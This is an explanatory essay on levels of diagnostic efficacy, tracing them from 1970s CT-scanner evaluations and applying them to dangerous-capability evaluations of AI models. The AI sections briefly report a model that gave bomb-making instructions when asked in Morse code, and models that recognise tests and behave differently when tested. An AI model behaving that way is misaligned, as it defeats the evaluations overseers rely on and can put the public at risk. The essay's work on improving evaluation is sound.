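# Levels of diagnostic efficacy, from technical quality to societal impact, and what they ask of AI evaluations

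## Why is an accurate test not always a useful one?

Levels of diagnostic efficacy sort the evidence about a medical test by what that evidence shows. Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury set out the best-known scheme in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991). Its six levels cover whether the equipment works, whether the results are correct, whether they change what a doctor believes, whether they change what the doctor does, whether patients end up healthier, and whether society gets enough for its money. They held that success at a lower level is necessary for success at a higher one but does not guarantee it. People who examine AI models for dangerous abilities have a similar problem, since a sound measurement of a model does not by itself protect anyone.

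### How accuracy works

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of test accuracy, defines a medical test as any method for collecting additional information about a patient's current or future health. Blood counts and questionnaires both qualify. The target condition is the disease or state that the test should detect. To find out whether the test detects it, researchers compare the test's results with those of a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present. For a shadow on a scan, the reference standard might be a biopsy. Bossuyt and colleagues use the term "gold standard" only for a reference standard that makes no errors, and some conditions don't have one.

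Each patient's test result, compared with the reference standard, is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose 1,000 people, 10% of whom have the condition, take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
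|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Test negative | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns of the table, but a doctor with a test result needs the probabilities calculated from the rows. Of the 270 people who test positive, 90 have the condition, so the positive predictive value, the probability of the condition after a positive result, is about 33%. Of the 730 who test negative, 720 don't have the condition, so the negative predictive value is 98.6%, which leaves a 1.4% chance of the condition after a negative result. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, argues that most clinicians misread sensitivity and specificity because they want to know the probability of the disease given the result, whereas sensitivity is the probability of a positive result given the disease.

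The test in the table detects nine in ten people who have the condition, but two thirds of its positive results are false. People without the condition outnumber people with it nine to one, so a 20% error rate among them produces 180 false positives per 1,000 people tested, compared with 90 true positives. The overall percentage of correct results is even less helpful for judging whether the test is useful. The test is right for 810 people in 1,000, while a doctor who ignored it and declared everybody healthy would be right for 900.

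Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers without a table. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. *Bayes at the Bedside*, which applies the rule to a blood marker in multiple sclerosis, writes it as:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability when the condition is present divided by its probability when the condition is absent. For a positive result it equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. For a negative result it equals (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. A prior probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A positive result multiplies these odds by 4.5, giving 0.5, or a probability of one third. A negative result multiplies them by 0.125,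 giving 0.0139, or a probability of about 1.4%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 carries no information because it leaves the odds unchanged.

The probability of having the condition after a positive result also depends heavily on how common the condition is among those tested. The same result would raise that probability to about 4% if only 1% of them had it, and to 82% if half of them did.

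A test's sensitivity and specificity can vary in practice, although textbook treatments, including Habibzadeh's, present them as fixed properties of the test, unlike predictive values, which change with prevalence. Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. A study that recruits only healthy people for comparison may misrepresent how the test performs in a clinic, where people without the disease often have other conditions. Habibzadeh cites an umbrella review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in which higher prevalence was associated with lower specificity and almost unchanged sensitivity.

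For tests that return a number, somebody also has to choose the cut-off. If high values indicate disease, raising the cut-off misses more true cases but produces fewer false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all cut-offs. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test.

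### From a result to a benefit

None of these measures shows whether patients get better. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, a review of guidance from agencies that appraise medical technologies, points out that testing rarely improves health directly. More accurate results have to lead to more appropriate diagnoses, the diagnoses have to lead to more appropriate treatment, and the treatment has to work. In general terms, the result changes a belief, the belief changes a decision, and the decision changes what happens to the patient. The combined effect of these changes across patients may or may not be worth what society pays for it.

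An accurate test can fail to be useful at any step between its result and its benefit to society. Clinicians who are still learning to trust a new test will often ignore its results, so it has no further effect. A doctor may also accept the result and carry on as before. If the doctor in the example above would treat a patient at a 10% probability of disease, and would still treat at 1.4%, neither result can change the treatment, however accurate the test. Even when a result does change the decision, the patient may not benefit. Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, give the example of a test with 99% accuracy for a condition that has no effective treatment. And a test that does help patients may cost so much that the same money would have helped more people elsewhere.

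A large English trial shows that a test can have good accuracy figures without a demonstrated benefit. The NHS-Galleri trial evaluated a blood test for many cancers at once, used alongside the usual screening, in about 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77. Gibbs (2026) reports in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* that fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer had a false positive, about a third of people with cancer tested positive, and about half of those with a positive result had cancer. These rounded figures imply a very high positive likelihood ratio, above 60, but a negative likelihood ratio of roughly 0.67, so a negative result does little to rule cancer out.

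The trial's main outcome, further along the chain, was whether fewer people would be diagnosed at stage 3 or 4, when cancer is harder to cure. The groups did not differ, so the trial missed its main goal. In the NHS-Galleri announcement, co-chief investigator Charles Swanton pointed to a drop of more than 20% in stage 4 cancers, a secondary goal specified in advance. That drop may well matter to patients, but stage at diagnosis is only a stand-in for living longer or better, and more results are still to come. The results published so far establish that a positive result from this test is informative, but not that offering the test to the public does good.

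A test that changes treatment cannot be presumed to help patients. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, on rules that help clinicians reach a diagnosis, cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised diagnostic trials in which a test's effects on further investigation and treatment did not correlate with its effects on patients. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* suggests why overall counts of changed decisions mislead. The benefit depends on whether the test identifies the patients who should have different care and whether that care is effective, so researchers need to specify beforehand which changes they expect to help. The whole sequence, from giving the test to the patient's outcome, is called the test-treatment pathway.

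Even careful reviewers often don't describe the later part of that pathway. Gopalakrishna and colleagues looked at 47 reviews of test accuracy from Cochrane, a network known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence. Thirty-three described some part of the pathway, but only eight of those explained what happens to patients after a false negative result, and only nine explained what happens after a false positive.

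A new test can also be useful without being more accurate than the old one. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* notes that it may be cheaper, quicker, safer or easier to access, or may spare people some anxiety. A study that measures only sensitivity and specificity would miss these benefits.

### Can it work, and does it work?

Health researchers distinguish efficacy from effectiveness. For the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *The Concepts of Efficacy and Safety* (1978), efficacy meant how likely a technology is to help people from a particular population with a particular medical problem when doctors use it under ideal conditions. Effectiveness is the benefit under average conditions. *Tempering implementation optimism* summarizes efficacy as "can it work?" and effectiveness as "does it work in practice?"

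Each part of the 1978 definition limits what a study can show. A trial of drugs for high blood pressure in the late 1960s found a benefit, but all its patients were men, and the Office warned against assuming the same efficacy in women. Conditions of use also matter because skill and equipment vary. A procedure that only a few highly trained physicians can perform may be efficacious but have little effectiveness in ordinary practice. By these definitions, a procedure that brings no benefit under ideal conditions will also bring none under ordinary ones.

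This gap is especially likely with tests, because somebody has to act on the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook, 2025) discusses ADEQUATE, a randomised trial of testing for respiratory viruses in emergency departments. Antibiotic prescribing fell by about 10% overall. Under the same protocol, it fell substantially at some hospitals, did not change at others, and rose at others. Claeys and colleagues conclude that a randomised trial can show only that a test is able to improve care, not that it will do so in every clinic. One of them works for the test maker bioMérieux, and they go on to argue for cheaper observational studies. The variation between hospitals is still hard to dismiss, and the 10% average would be a poor forecast for any one of them.

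### An evaluation as a test, a model as the patient

Developers and governments test AI models much as doctors test patients. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and distinguishes having a capability from displaying it. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluators failed to draw it out. A safety evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a failure that researchers discovered only after its release.

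In the comparison with medicine, the AI model corresponds to the patient and the evaluation to the diagnostic test. The target condition is a dangerous capability or tendency. Developers and officials are in the position of clinicians, who read the result and decide what to do. The treatment is a safeguard, a delay or a restriction on use.

A patient takes the test, receives the treatment and lives with the outcome, but in AI evaluation the model is tested, the developer decides what to do, and the public lives with the outcome. A missed danger harms the public. If the evaluation raises a false alarm, the developer loses time and money and users lose a service. A clinician weighing these two kinds of error has one patient's interests to consider, while a developer has its own interest in avoiding false alarms.

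Finding a reference standard is also difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the developer Google DeepMind, describes a dangerous capability evaluation as measuring performance on proxy tasks to judge whether a model is near a threshold at which severe harm becomes possible. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but evaluators can check whether the model helps with a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. They can also run an uplift trial, which compares how people perform on a difficult task with and without the model. These results are evidence about the target condition, but evaluators have no equivalent of a biopsy to compare them with, so sensitivity and specificity in the strict sense are mostly unknown.

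*The Singapore Consensus* concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. In diagnostic terms, a negative result did not lower the odds enough. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Unlike a blood sample, a model that can do this may behave differently because it is being tested.

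An accurate AI evaluation may also fail to improve decisions or outcomes. Suppose an evaluation correctly shows that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. The developer's managers may not believe the result, or may believe it and release the model anyway. They may add a safeguard that users get around within a week, or one that holds while another company releases an equally capable model without one. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those evaluations affected decisions, but how much safer they made the public depends on how well the safeguards work, which the evaluations could not measure in advance.

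### Two uses of the levels in AI

Radiologists already apply the six levels to AI products, rather than to evaluations of AI. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, used the levels to sort the published evidence on 173 AI products with European certification for reading medical images. By March 2023, 34% of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence, 35% had evidence only of technical performance or accuracy, and 31% had some evidence of an effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs. In that work, the AI product is the diagnostic tool, the patient is a human being, and the clinician is the radiologist who reads the product's output.

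When a laboratory evaluates a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities, the model is the thing being tested rather than the test, so the levels apply to the evaluation. This is easy to confuse with applying the levels to a diagnostic model, because the same number can appear in both cases. Suppose an image-reading model finds 95% of the tumours in a benchmark, a fixed set of scans with known answers. For a hospital judging the model, 95% is its sensitivity on those scans. A regulator judging the benchmark needs to know how accurately its scores separate models that will be safe in hospitals from models that will not, which can't be determined from one model's score.

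## How did CT scanning give rise to levels of efficacy?

The levels of efficacy took shape in the 1970s during a dispute about computed tomography (CT) scanners. American hospitals had bought hundreds of them before anyone had shown that scanning made patients healthier. On an ordinary X-ray film, organs overlap and obscure one another. A CT scanner passes X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer uses the readings to reconstruct an image of a thin cross-section. It can detect differences in density a tenth as large as those visible on film, so doctors could now see the soft tissue of the brain, which the skull had largely hidden.

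Neurologists had good reason to want CT scanners. An older way to look for brain tumours was pneumoencephalography, in which a doctor injected air into the spinal canal, let it rise into the cavities of the brain and X-rayed their outline. The procedure kept patients in hospital for four to ten days and was occasionally fatal, whereas most patients only had to lie still for a CT scan.

### Buying on faith

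Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, devised the CT scanner in 1967, and a London hospital received a prototype for use on patients in October 1971. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1978), the Mayo Clinic installed the first commercial unit in the United States in June 1973. The country had 45 scanners by the end of 1974 and 196 a year later. In 1975 customers ordered twice as many scanners as manufacturers shipped. Manufacturers reported 921 in operation at the end of 1977.

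Research on CT lagged well behind purchases of scanners. By June 1975, when American buyers had installed or purchased 100 units, the English-language literature contained 13 clinical papers on CT, according to a count by Creditor and Garrett cited in Boyle's 1983 doctoral thesis at McGill University, *Comparative Clinical Efficacy of Computed Tomography, Ultrasonography, and Nuclear Medicine*. The medical physicist Michel Ter-Pogossian, whose centre was among the first in the United States to use the scanner, said in 1976 that radiology had never before been "willing to purchase on faith such costly equipment".

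*Computed Tomography Scanners* (1978), a report by the federal audit agency GAO, put the price of a scanner at $300,000 to $700,000 and its running costs at several hundred thousand dollars a year. It warned that the country might have 2,500 scanners by 1980. Some states had already imposed moratoria on buying them.

Doctors who ordered scans had little reason to limit them, since they charged a fee for each test and insurers and public programmes paid much of it. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a head scanner made a profit of between $51,000 and $291,000 in 1976. Until that year, makers of medical devices, unlike drug makers, did not have to prove that their products worked before selling them. Two Senate committees asked the Office to investigate, and one of them wanted to know whether costly technologies should need some justification before they came into general use.

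The Office noted that researchers had examined CT more thoroughly than most other devices at a similar stage, and it did not conclude that hospitals had been wrong to buy scanners. The National Institutes of Health had started a trial in 1973, but the machines spread while the data were still coming in. Other devices also spread before they had been fully evaluated, but CT was unusually expensive.

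### What is the benefit of a picture?

Much of the early research concerned accuracy. In most published studies of head scanning, CT gave the correct diagnosis in 80 to 100% of patients. But the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that many researchers had checked the scans only against other tests or the later course of the illness. The results were less favorable in a comparison with autopsies, which completely confirmed the CT diagnosis in 55% of patients and partly confirmed it in another 33%. CT had shown about a third of all the lesions that the autopsies revealed. Another third were too small for the scanner to resolve. It missed the rest although they were large enough, but probably no other technique of the time would have shown those either.

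Better accuracy studies would not have settled what counts as a benefit from a scan. The Office defined efficacy in terms of benefit to patients, but a scanner cannot improve anybody's health by itself. A drug's benefit is an improvement in the patient's condition, while a scan's benefit could be several things. Perhaps it is enough that the scan helps a doctor reach a diagnosis. Perhaps it should also replace another test or lead to the right treatment, which may be no treatment if the disease is incurable or the patient turns out to be well. On a stricter reading, a test for an untreatable disease has no efficacy, however good the picture. The Office left these questions open and said it was controversial to judge diagnostic technologies by patient outcome.

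The ambiguity had practical consequences. Under the law the US Food and Drug Administration applies to devices, a device counted as effective if it had the effect its label claimed, and manufacturers largely determined the claim. The agency therefore judged diagnostic devices on grounds other than patient outcome, and its advisory panels recommended that existing CT scanners only have to meet technical performance standards. A ruling that a scanner performed as labelled was of little use to planning agencies, which had to decide how many scanners a region needed, or to insurers, which had to decide which scans to pay for.

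### Two sets of levels

One way round the difficulty is to stop using a single meaning of efficacy and specify the level at which a test has demonstrated it. The Office of Technology Assessment described two such schemes. Harvey Fineberg and colleagues, who had studied CT head scanning, proposed five levels. The American College of Radiology used three, which it called Efficacy-1 to Efficacy-3, or E-1 to E-3.

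| Question about the test | Fineberg and colleagues | College of Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Does the device work reliably and deliver accurate information? | Technical capability | No separate level |
| Does it permit accurate diagnoses? | Diagnostic accuracy | No separate level |
| Does the result change the doctor's estimate of what is wrong? | No separate level | E-1 |
| Does it replace other diagnostic procedures? | Diagnostic impact | Part of E-2 |
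| Does it affect treatment? | Therapeutic impact | E-2 |
| Does it improve the patient's health? | Patient outcome | E-3 |

The schemes differ most in the middle of the table. For Fineberg's group, diagnostic impact meant that a scan replaced other procedures, including biopsy and exploratory surgery. E-1 was how far the result shifted the doctor's estimate of the probability of a diagnosis. A scan can do one without the other. It may replace a dangerous test but leave doctors as certain as that test would have, or it may change a doctor's mind but not stop the doctor from ordering the other tests to make sure. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* covers both in its six levels. It has separate levels for technical quality and accuracy, as in Fineberg's scheme, and one for the doctor's thinking, as in the College's.

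The College's scheme came from a committee on efficacy studies under the radiologist Lee Lusted. The committee held that efficacy in its fullest sense should include a test's effect on the final outcome of the patient's illness. Fineberg and colleagues published their CT study in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1977. Lusted replied with a letter, *Efficacy of diagnostic X-ray examination* (1978), in which he claimed priority for two of the study's ideas, defining efficacy as levels in a hierarchy and measuring a result's impact through the probabilities that physicians assign to diagnoses. According to Lusted, Thornbury, Edwards and Fryback had developed and pilot-tested both at the University of Michigan from 1971 to 1973, as part of the College's work.

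Lusted was not a neutral witness, but there is some support for the claim. Boyle cites a paper that the Michigan group published in 1975, two years before Fineberg's study, for both the concept of diagnostic efficacy and the use of probabilities to measure it. The Michigan researchers were studying conventional X-ray examinations and began before the Mayo Clinic had its scanner, so strictly speaking CT did not give rise to the first levels. But CT gave people outside radiology a reason to care about the distinction, and it provided enough money and patients to test it.

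### The first impact studies

Fineberg's group studied 194 patients who had head scans. Before each scan, the researchers asked the physician what other tests and treatment the patient would need if no scanner were available. They then compared these plans with what the physician did after the scan. Patients needed fewer other tests than planned. Treatment plans changed for 19% of the patients, or 15% excluding changes for patients who soon died and could not have benefited from them. Some physicians started a new treatment or abandoned an old plan, while others only aimed an operation or radiotherapy more precisely.

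This design depends on what physicians say they would have done in a situation they did not face. The Michigan researchers had found that clinicians were often unwilling to write a treatment plan for a patient who had not yet had the test, so the College left choice of treatment out of its own study. Stated plans about further testing can also mislead. Wortzman and Holgate had used physicians' plans to project how far CT would reduce the use of other brain tests, but Boyle describes a follow-up in which they found that the projected reductions had not happened. They blamed a shortage of scanner time and poor scheduling, which is plausible.

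Evidence on scans of the rest of the body was thinner. Wittenberg, Fineberg and colleagues (1978), in *Clinical efficacy of computed body tomography*, asked referring physicians about the first 184 patients in their study. CT improved diagnostic understanding in 41% of patients and contributed to a change of therapy in 17%. In another 10%, it made the planned treatment more precise. In 43%, it reassured the physician about the existing plan, which may have value to the doctor or patient but doesn't change the treatment. Where physicians had provisionally planned an operation, CT contributed to a decision not to operate in 21% of cases. Wittenberg and colleagues concluded that the measured value of CT depends on the clinical problem and on the level of efficacy used to judge it.

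Their later, larger series, as Boyle reports it, shows the gap between the levels more clearly. CT substantially improved understanding in 45% of cases and impaired it in 8%. Only 29% of the substantial improvements led to a different choice of treatment. These figures are based on the opinions of physicians, who filled in the final questionnaire when the patient left hospital, sometimes weeks after the scan. The researchers also left out 30% of the eligible patients, including some whose scans had failed technically. Boyle objects that failed scans are a limitation of the machine and should have counted against it.

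Other researchers rated CT less favourably. Robbins, Pugatch and colleagues (1978), in *Observations on the medical efficacy of computed tomography*, reviewed 687 scans of the chest and abdomen and judged that 16% gave information that was not otherwise available and that altered diagnosis, prognosis or therapy. They credited the scans with sparing patients 34 operations. Most patients at their hospital had already had an ultrasound, and doctors generally did not order CT if that had settled the question, so CT was used for the difficult cases. In San Francisco, Baker and Way reviewed the records of 202 patients and rated 84% of the scans as having minimal, no or negative value. In 43% of the cases, simpler tests had already answered the question. Boyle criticises both studies because the researchers rated the scans themselves, retrospectively and without firm criteria. The low scores may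 also reflect how freely doctors were ordering scans as much as the value of the scanner.

To avoid relying on opinions, several groups compared what happened to patients before and after a hospital acquired its scanner. In the most striking result, the share of head-injury patients at a London hospital who had exploratory surgery fell from 33% to 2%. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that mortality did not differ between the two periods, though nobody had checked that the two groups of patients were comparable.

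Two American studies had similar results. *Efficacy of computed tomography of the head in changing patient care* (1978) compares all neurological and neurosurgical admissions to Johns Hopkins Hospital in the six months before the scanner arrived with those seven to twelve months after. The later patients had fewer invasive tests, but their diagnostic workup cost more overall. Total costs fell by more than $2,500 per patient for people with tumours and rose for people with cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke. Morbidity and mortality did not change. *Impact of computed tomography on the care of patients with suspected hydrocephalus* (1978), on patients who might have excess fluid in the brain, reports significantly fewer pneumoencephalograms, which are invasive X-ray tests, and a diagnostic workup that cost 22% less. Treatment, discharge diagnoses and the speed of the workup did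 not differ.

Unchanged mortality is weak evidence that CT did patients no good. Many of them had conditions that doctors could not treat well, and death counts do not measure pain, disability or worry. A patient who has a scan instead of pneumoencephalography, which involves injecting air into the spinal canal, is better off even if everything afterwards is the same. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that avoiding dangerous procedures could itself improve outcomes. Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate a new machine's effect. The use of pneumoencephalography, for example, had started to fall before CT was available. Still, these studies are fairly good evidence that a scanner could transform the diagnostic workup without any visible effect on treatment or survival.

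Randomised trials of CT came late. Boyle describes one by Dixon and colleagues, published in 1981, as the first to compare abdominal CT with conventional imaging. It had results for 53 patients with a lump in the abdomen. Diagnosis took an average of 9.6 days in the CT group and 18.7 days in the group that had other imaging, but both groups had about the same number of hazardous tests and exploratory operations. With so few patients, the trial could have detected only large differences.

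Boyle's own trial randomly assigned 231 hospital patients with suspected liver masses or pancreatic disorders to different kinds of scan. For the pancreas, CT changed doctors' diagnostic opinions more than ultrasound did, but the two did not differ on measures of patient management, such as further testing. For the liver, CT changed opinions no more than the other scans did, and nuclear medicine, which images a radioactive tracer in the body, did best on management. Because the patients were assigned at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain these results. The trial is therefore better evidence than the earlier surveys that a gain at one level need not lead to a gain at the next.

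In September 1979 the College of Radiology declared that the diagnostic efficacy of CT was no longer in question. Yet in 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment found that most evaluations of CT still dealt only with technical capability and diagnostic accuracy. Few addressed therapy, and even fewer addressed patient outcomes. *Computed tomography cost and efficacy implications* had called long-term outcome the most important criterion, but said that assessing it would take many years of carefully controlled studies. The Office of Technology Assessment had given much the same explanation in 1978 for diagnostic technologies in general, saying that assessment often stopped at technical capability and accuracy because those two levels were the easiest to study.

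## What are Fryback and Thornbury's six levels?

Few published studies of CT addressed whether it helped patients, and anyone who wanted to know had to search for them. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, Fryback and Thornbury, both from the Michigan group, presented six levels for sorting and appraising studies of imaging. Each level corresponds to one kind of effect that a study can measure.

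"Efficacy" in the names of the levels has its 1978 meaning of benefit under ideal conditions. But Fryback and Thornbury conceded that efficacy, effectiveness and usefulness overlap in meaning, according to *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing* (Hayeems, Dimmock and colleagues, 2020), which applies the levels to genetic tests. In practice, researchers also assign studies of ordinary care to the levels.

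### From the image to society

Level 1, technical efficacy, is whether a machine can produce images good enough to use. Researchers may be able to test this without patients. According to the National Academies' *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, which predates the 1991 paper, an early assessment might use cadavers to see how well a new technique shows the anatomy of different parts of the body. For software that analyses images, typical measures are its error rate and whether it gives the same answer when it processes the same scan again.

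The sensitivity, specificity and ROC curves described earlier belong to level 2, diagnostic accuracy efficacy. Fryback and Thornbury attached these figures to the interpretation of the images. An accuracy study therefore measures the machine and its reader together, and a less experienced radiologist may get worse figures from the same machine. These studies are usually cross-sectional, meaning that researchers test each patient once and compare the reading with a reference standard. This is fairly quick and inexpensive, but a poor choice of patients can distort the result. Early studies of radionuclide ventriculography, a heart scan that uses a radioactive tracer, put its specificity for coronary artery disease at 93%, but a later study put it at 49%. The National Academies attributed the overly high early figure to bias in the selection of patients.

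At level 3, diagnostic-thinking efficacy, researchers study whether a scan's result changes the ordering doctor's estimate of what is wrong with the patient. They can ask for that estimate before and after the doctor sees the result, or run a randomised trial in which only some doctors receive the result. The findings depend on the doctors as well as on the scan, since a specialist may already expect a result that surprises a junior doctor.

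Therapeutic efficacy, level 4, concerns whether a test changes the plan for managing the patient. Typical measures are the share of patients whose treatment changes and the number of procedures that doctors cancel. Researchers can compare plans made before the test with what doctors did afterwards, as Fineberg's group did for head scans, or run a randomised trial. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues, 2024) gives an increase in operations as an example of an effect at this level, but more surgery can also harm patients.

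Researchers disagree about where level 3 ends and level 4 begins. Hayeems and colleagues count a scan that makes a further test unnecessary as affecting diagnostic thinking (level 3), because the doctor is still working out what is wrong. Reviewers of AI products for radiology count an effect on follow-up examinations as therapeutic (level 4). Comparing results at these two levels across reviews from different fields can therefore be misleading.

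A scan can reveal something new without changing the patient's care. Nebelung, Wotschel and colleagues (2023), in *ICU patients with infectious complications after abdominopelvic surgery*, reviewed 143 CT scans from a hospital in Dresden. The patients were in intensive care with signs of infection after surgery on the abdomen or pelvis, and the hospital routinely scanned the chest as well as the abdomen. In 23 scans (16.1%), the chest images showed something that an abdominal scan alone would have missed. Only one such finding (0.7% of scans) changed a patient's care, when doctors started antibiotics for pneumonia. Seven scans showed blood clots around catheters, but those patients were all already receiving anti-clotting drugs. Three others showed a misplaced breathing tube, which an ordinary chest X-ray had already revealed.

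The 16.1% counts extra findings, which Nebelung and colleagues used because changes in diagnostic thinking are very hard to measure. They acknowledged that a clear chest scan can also change a doctor's mind. They relied on one physician to search the hospital's records afterwards for changes in care. Still, one change in 143 scans is little benefit for the extra radiation. The result applies to these patients, not to chest CT in general. An older study they cite found that about half of 558 scans affected treatment in an intensive care unit where more than half of the patients had lung disease.

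Level 5, patient outcome efficacy, concerns whether patients who have the test do better than similar patients who do not. Researchers measure survival, complications, quality of life or time in hospital. The most convincing design is a trial that randomly assigns patients to have the test or not. A cohort study, which follows tested and untested patients without assigning them, can be larger and longer, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Fryback and Thornbury also allowed researchers to calculate the effect on outcomes rather than measure it.

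Emergency endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the gut through a flexible tube, failed at this level in randomised trials. The National Academies report that in patients bleeding from the upper gut, it gave doctors more diagnostic information but did not change rates of surgery, time in hospital or deaths. They concluded that, on balance, the examination could not be considered beneficial.

Level 6, societal efficacy, covers the effects of a test on a whole population, including everyone who bears the costs. Economists compare the costs of testing with its benefits, often measured in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the person's health during it. A test may fail at this level because a cheaper one works as well. Electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, is very accurate and spread quickly through hospitals. It may also lead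 to more operative deliveries. Two reviews found little rigorous evidence that its routine use benefited patients, and the older method of listening to the heartbeat at intervals cost less.

Boverhof and colleagues add a seventh level, local efficacy, which covers whether the earlier findings hold in a particular hospital with its own patients, equipment and routines. A buyer might want evidence at this level because results can vary between hospitals. In the ADEQUATE trial, a test for respiratory viruses reduced antibiotic use in some hospitals but not in others.

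### What a lower level implies about a higher one

Fryback and Thornbury claimed that demonstrating efficacy at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" to assure efficacy at the higher levels. Boverhof and colleagues give a hypothetical example of software meant to detect blocked arteries in the brain scans of people with suspected strokes. If the software cannot process the scans reliably, it will not find the blockages. If it finds them no better than chance, it gives doctors no good reason to change their assessment of a patient. If their assessment doesn't change, the software gives them no reason to order a thrombectomy, an operation to remove the clot. And if nobody's treatment changes, the software cannot reduce brain damage by improving treatment.

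Success at a low level implies much less, because radiologists may already have been finding the blockages, or the hospital may have nobody who can remove a clot. A reviewer therefore has reason to stop when a test fails at a low level, but can never assume from success at one level that the test will succeed at the next.

Hayeems and colleagues, who use the levels, accept only part of the claim. They hold that strict dependence between levels ends at level 3 for whole-genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of a person's DNA. A diagnosis may lead relatives to get tested, which benefits the family even if the patient's treatment does not change. They also count knowledge and relief from uncertainty as patient outcomes. That is reasonable for families who have spent years looking for a diagnosis, but it also makes it easier to call a test useful. The group included staff of Illumina, which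 sells sequencing machines.

A study's level is also separate from its quality. A small, badly run outcome study addresses level 5, but it may be worse evidence than a careful accuracy study at level 2. The MDRC Technology Assessment Program of the US Department of Veterans Affairs used a framework that assigns studies of diagnostic tests both a quality level and an efficacy level.

### The six levels for an AI evaluation

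The table below shows what each level means for an evaluation of a general-purpose AI model. Its main example is an evaluation of whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

| Level | Whom or what medical researchers study | Question for an AI evaluation | A concrete measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | The machine | Does the evaluation give a stable result? | Spread of scores when evaluators run the same test on the same model 20 times |
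| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | The machine and its reader | Do the results separate models with the dangerous capability from models without it? | Agreement between the test's verdicts and a reference standard, such as uplift trials of the same models |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | The clinician's beliefs | Does the result change what managers or officials believe? | Shift in officials' estimates of the probability that the model would help a novice |
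| 4. Therapeutic | The clinician's plan for the patient | Does the result change what they do? | Share of release decisions that the result altered, by delay, restriction or added safeguards |
| 5. Patient outcome | Patients | Is the public safer? | Harm averted, such as fewer successful attacks with a model's help than without the evaluation |
| 6. Societal | The population | Is the testing regime worth its cost? | Value of the harm averted, minus the costs of testing, delay and lost uses |

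At level 1, the "machine" in an evaluation consists of the questions, the software that puts them to the model, and the people or programs that grade the answers. Suppose evaluators treat any score above 65% as a warning, and the same model scores 62% on one run and 71% on the next. They cannot tell from a single run whether the model is above the threshold, so they need to average more runs or repair the test before its accuracy is worth studying. A test with perfectly stable scores can still fail at level 2, because a model may answer textbook questions about pathogens correctly every time and yet be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

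Levels 3 and 4 are harder to study for AI because there are so few cases. Fineberg's group had 194 patients, whereas a developer may release only a few major models in a year, so a percentage of altered decisions would be imprecise. It is also unclear what the managers would have decided without the result. Evaluators could ask managers to write down their estimates and provisional decisions before they see the scores, as the CT studies did with physicians. This would take little effort, though managers who expect a bad result may already have planned for it.

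AI evaluation differs most from medicine at level 5, because researchers have to look for the benefit in the public rather than in the model that was tested. The worst harms are also rare, so years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that testing had prevented one. Researchers would probably have to count more frequent harms, such as fraud or smaller cyberattacks, and argue that these are informative about the rare ones.

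### Auditing a body of evidence

Fryback and Thornbury designed the levels to sort studies, and reviewers still use them that way, including outside imaging. Claeys and colleagues report that the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services uses them, along with other frameworks, to decide what to pay for. They add that the trials manufacturers run before launching a laboratory test mostly produce evidence at levels 1 and 2, which may not be enough for a payment decision.

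Sorting studies into the levels takes judgement. Assiri, Dawasaz and colleagues (2020), in *Cone beam computed tomography (CBCT) in periodontal diseases*, used the levels to review research on a type of dental CT scan in patients with gum disease. They found 18 studies of accuracy, eight of patient outcomes, and one each of diagnostic thinking, treatment and societal effects. They conclude from the eight outcome studies that the scan is a reliable tool for assessing patients after treatment, which suggests that these studies used the scan to measure the results of treatment. A trial that compares two treatments in this way is evidence about the treatments. To reach level 5, patient outcomes, a trial has to compare patients who have the scan with patients who do not.

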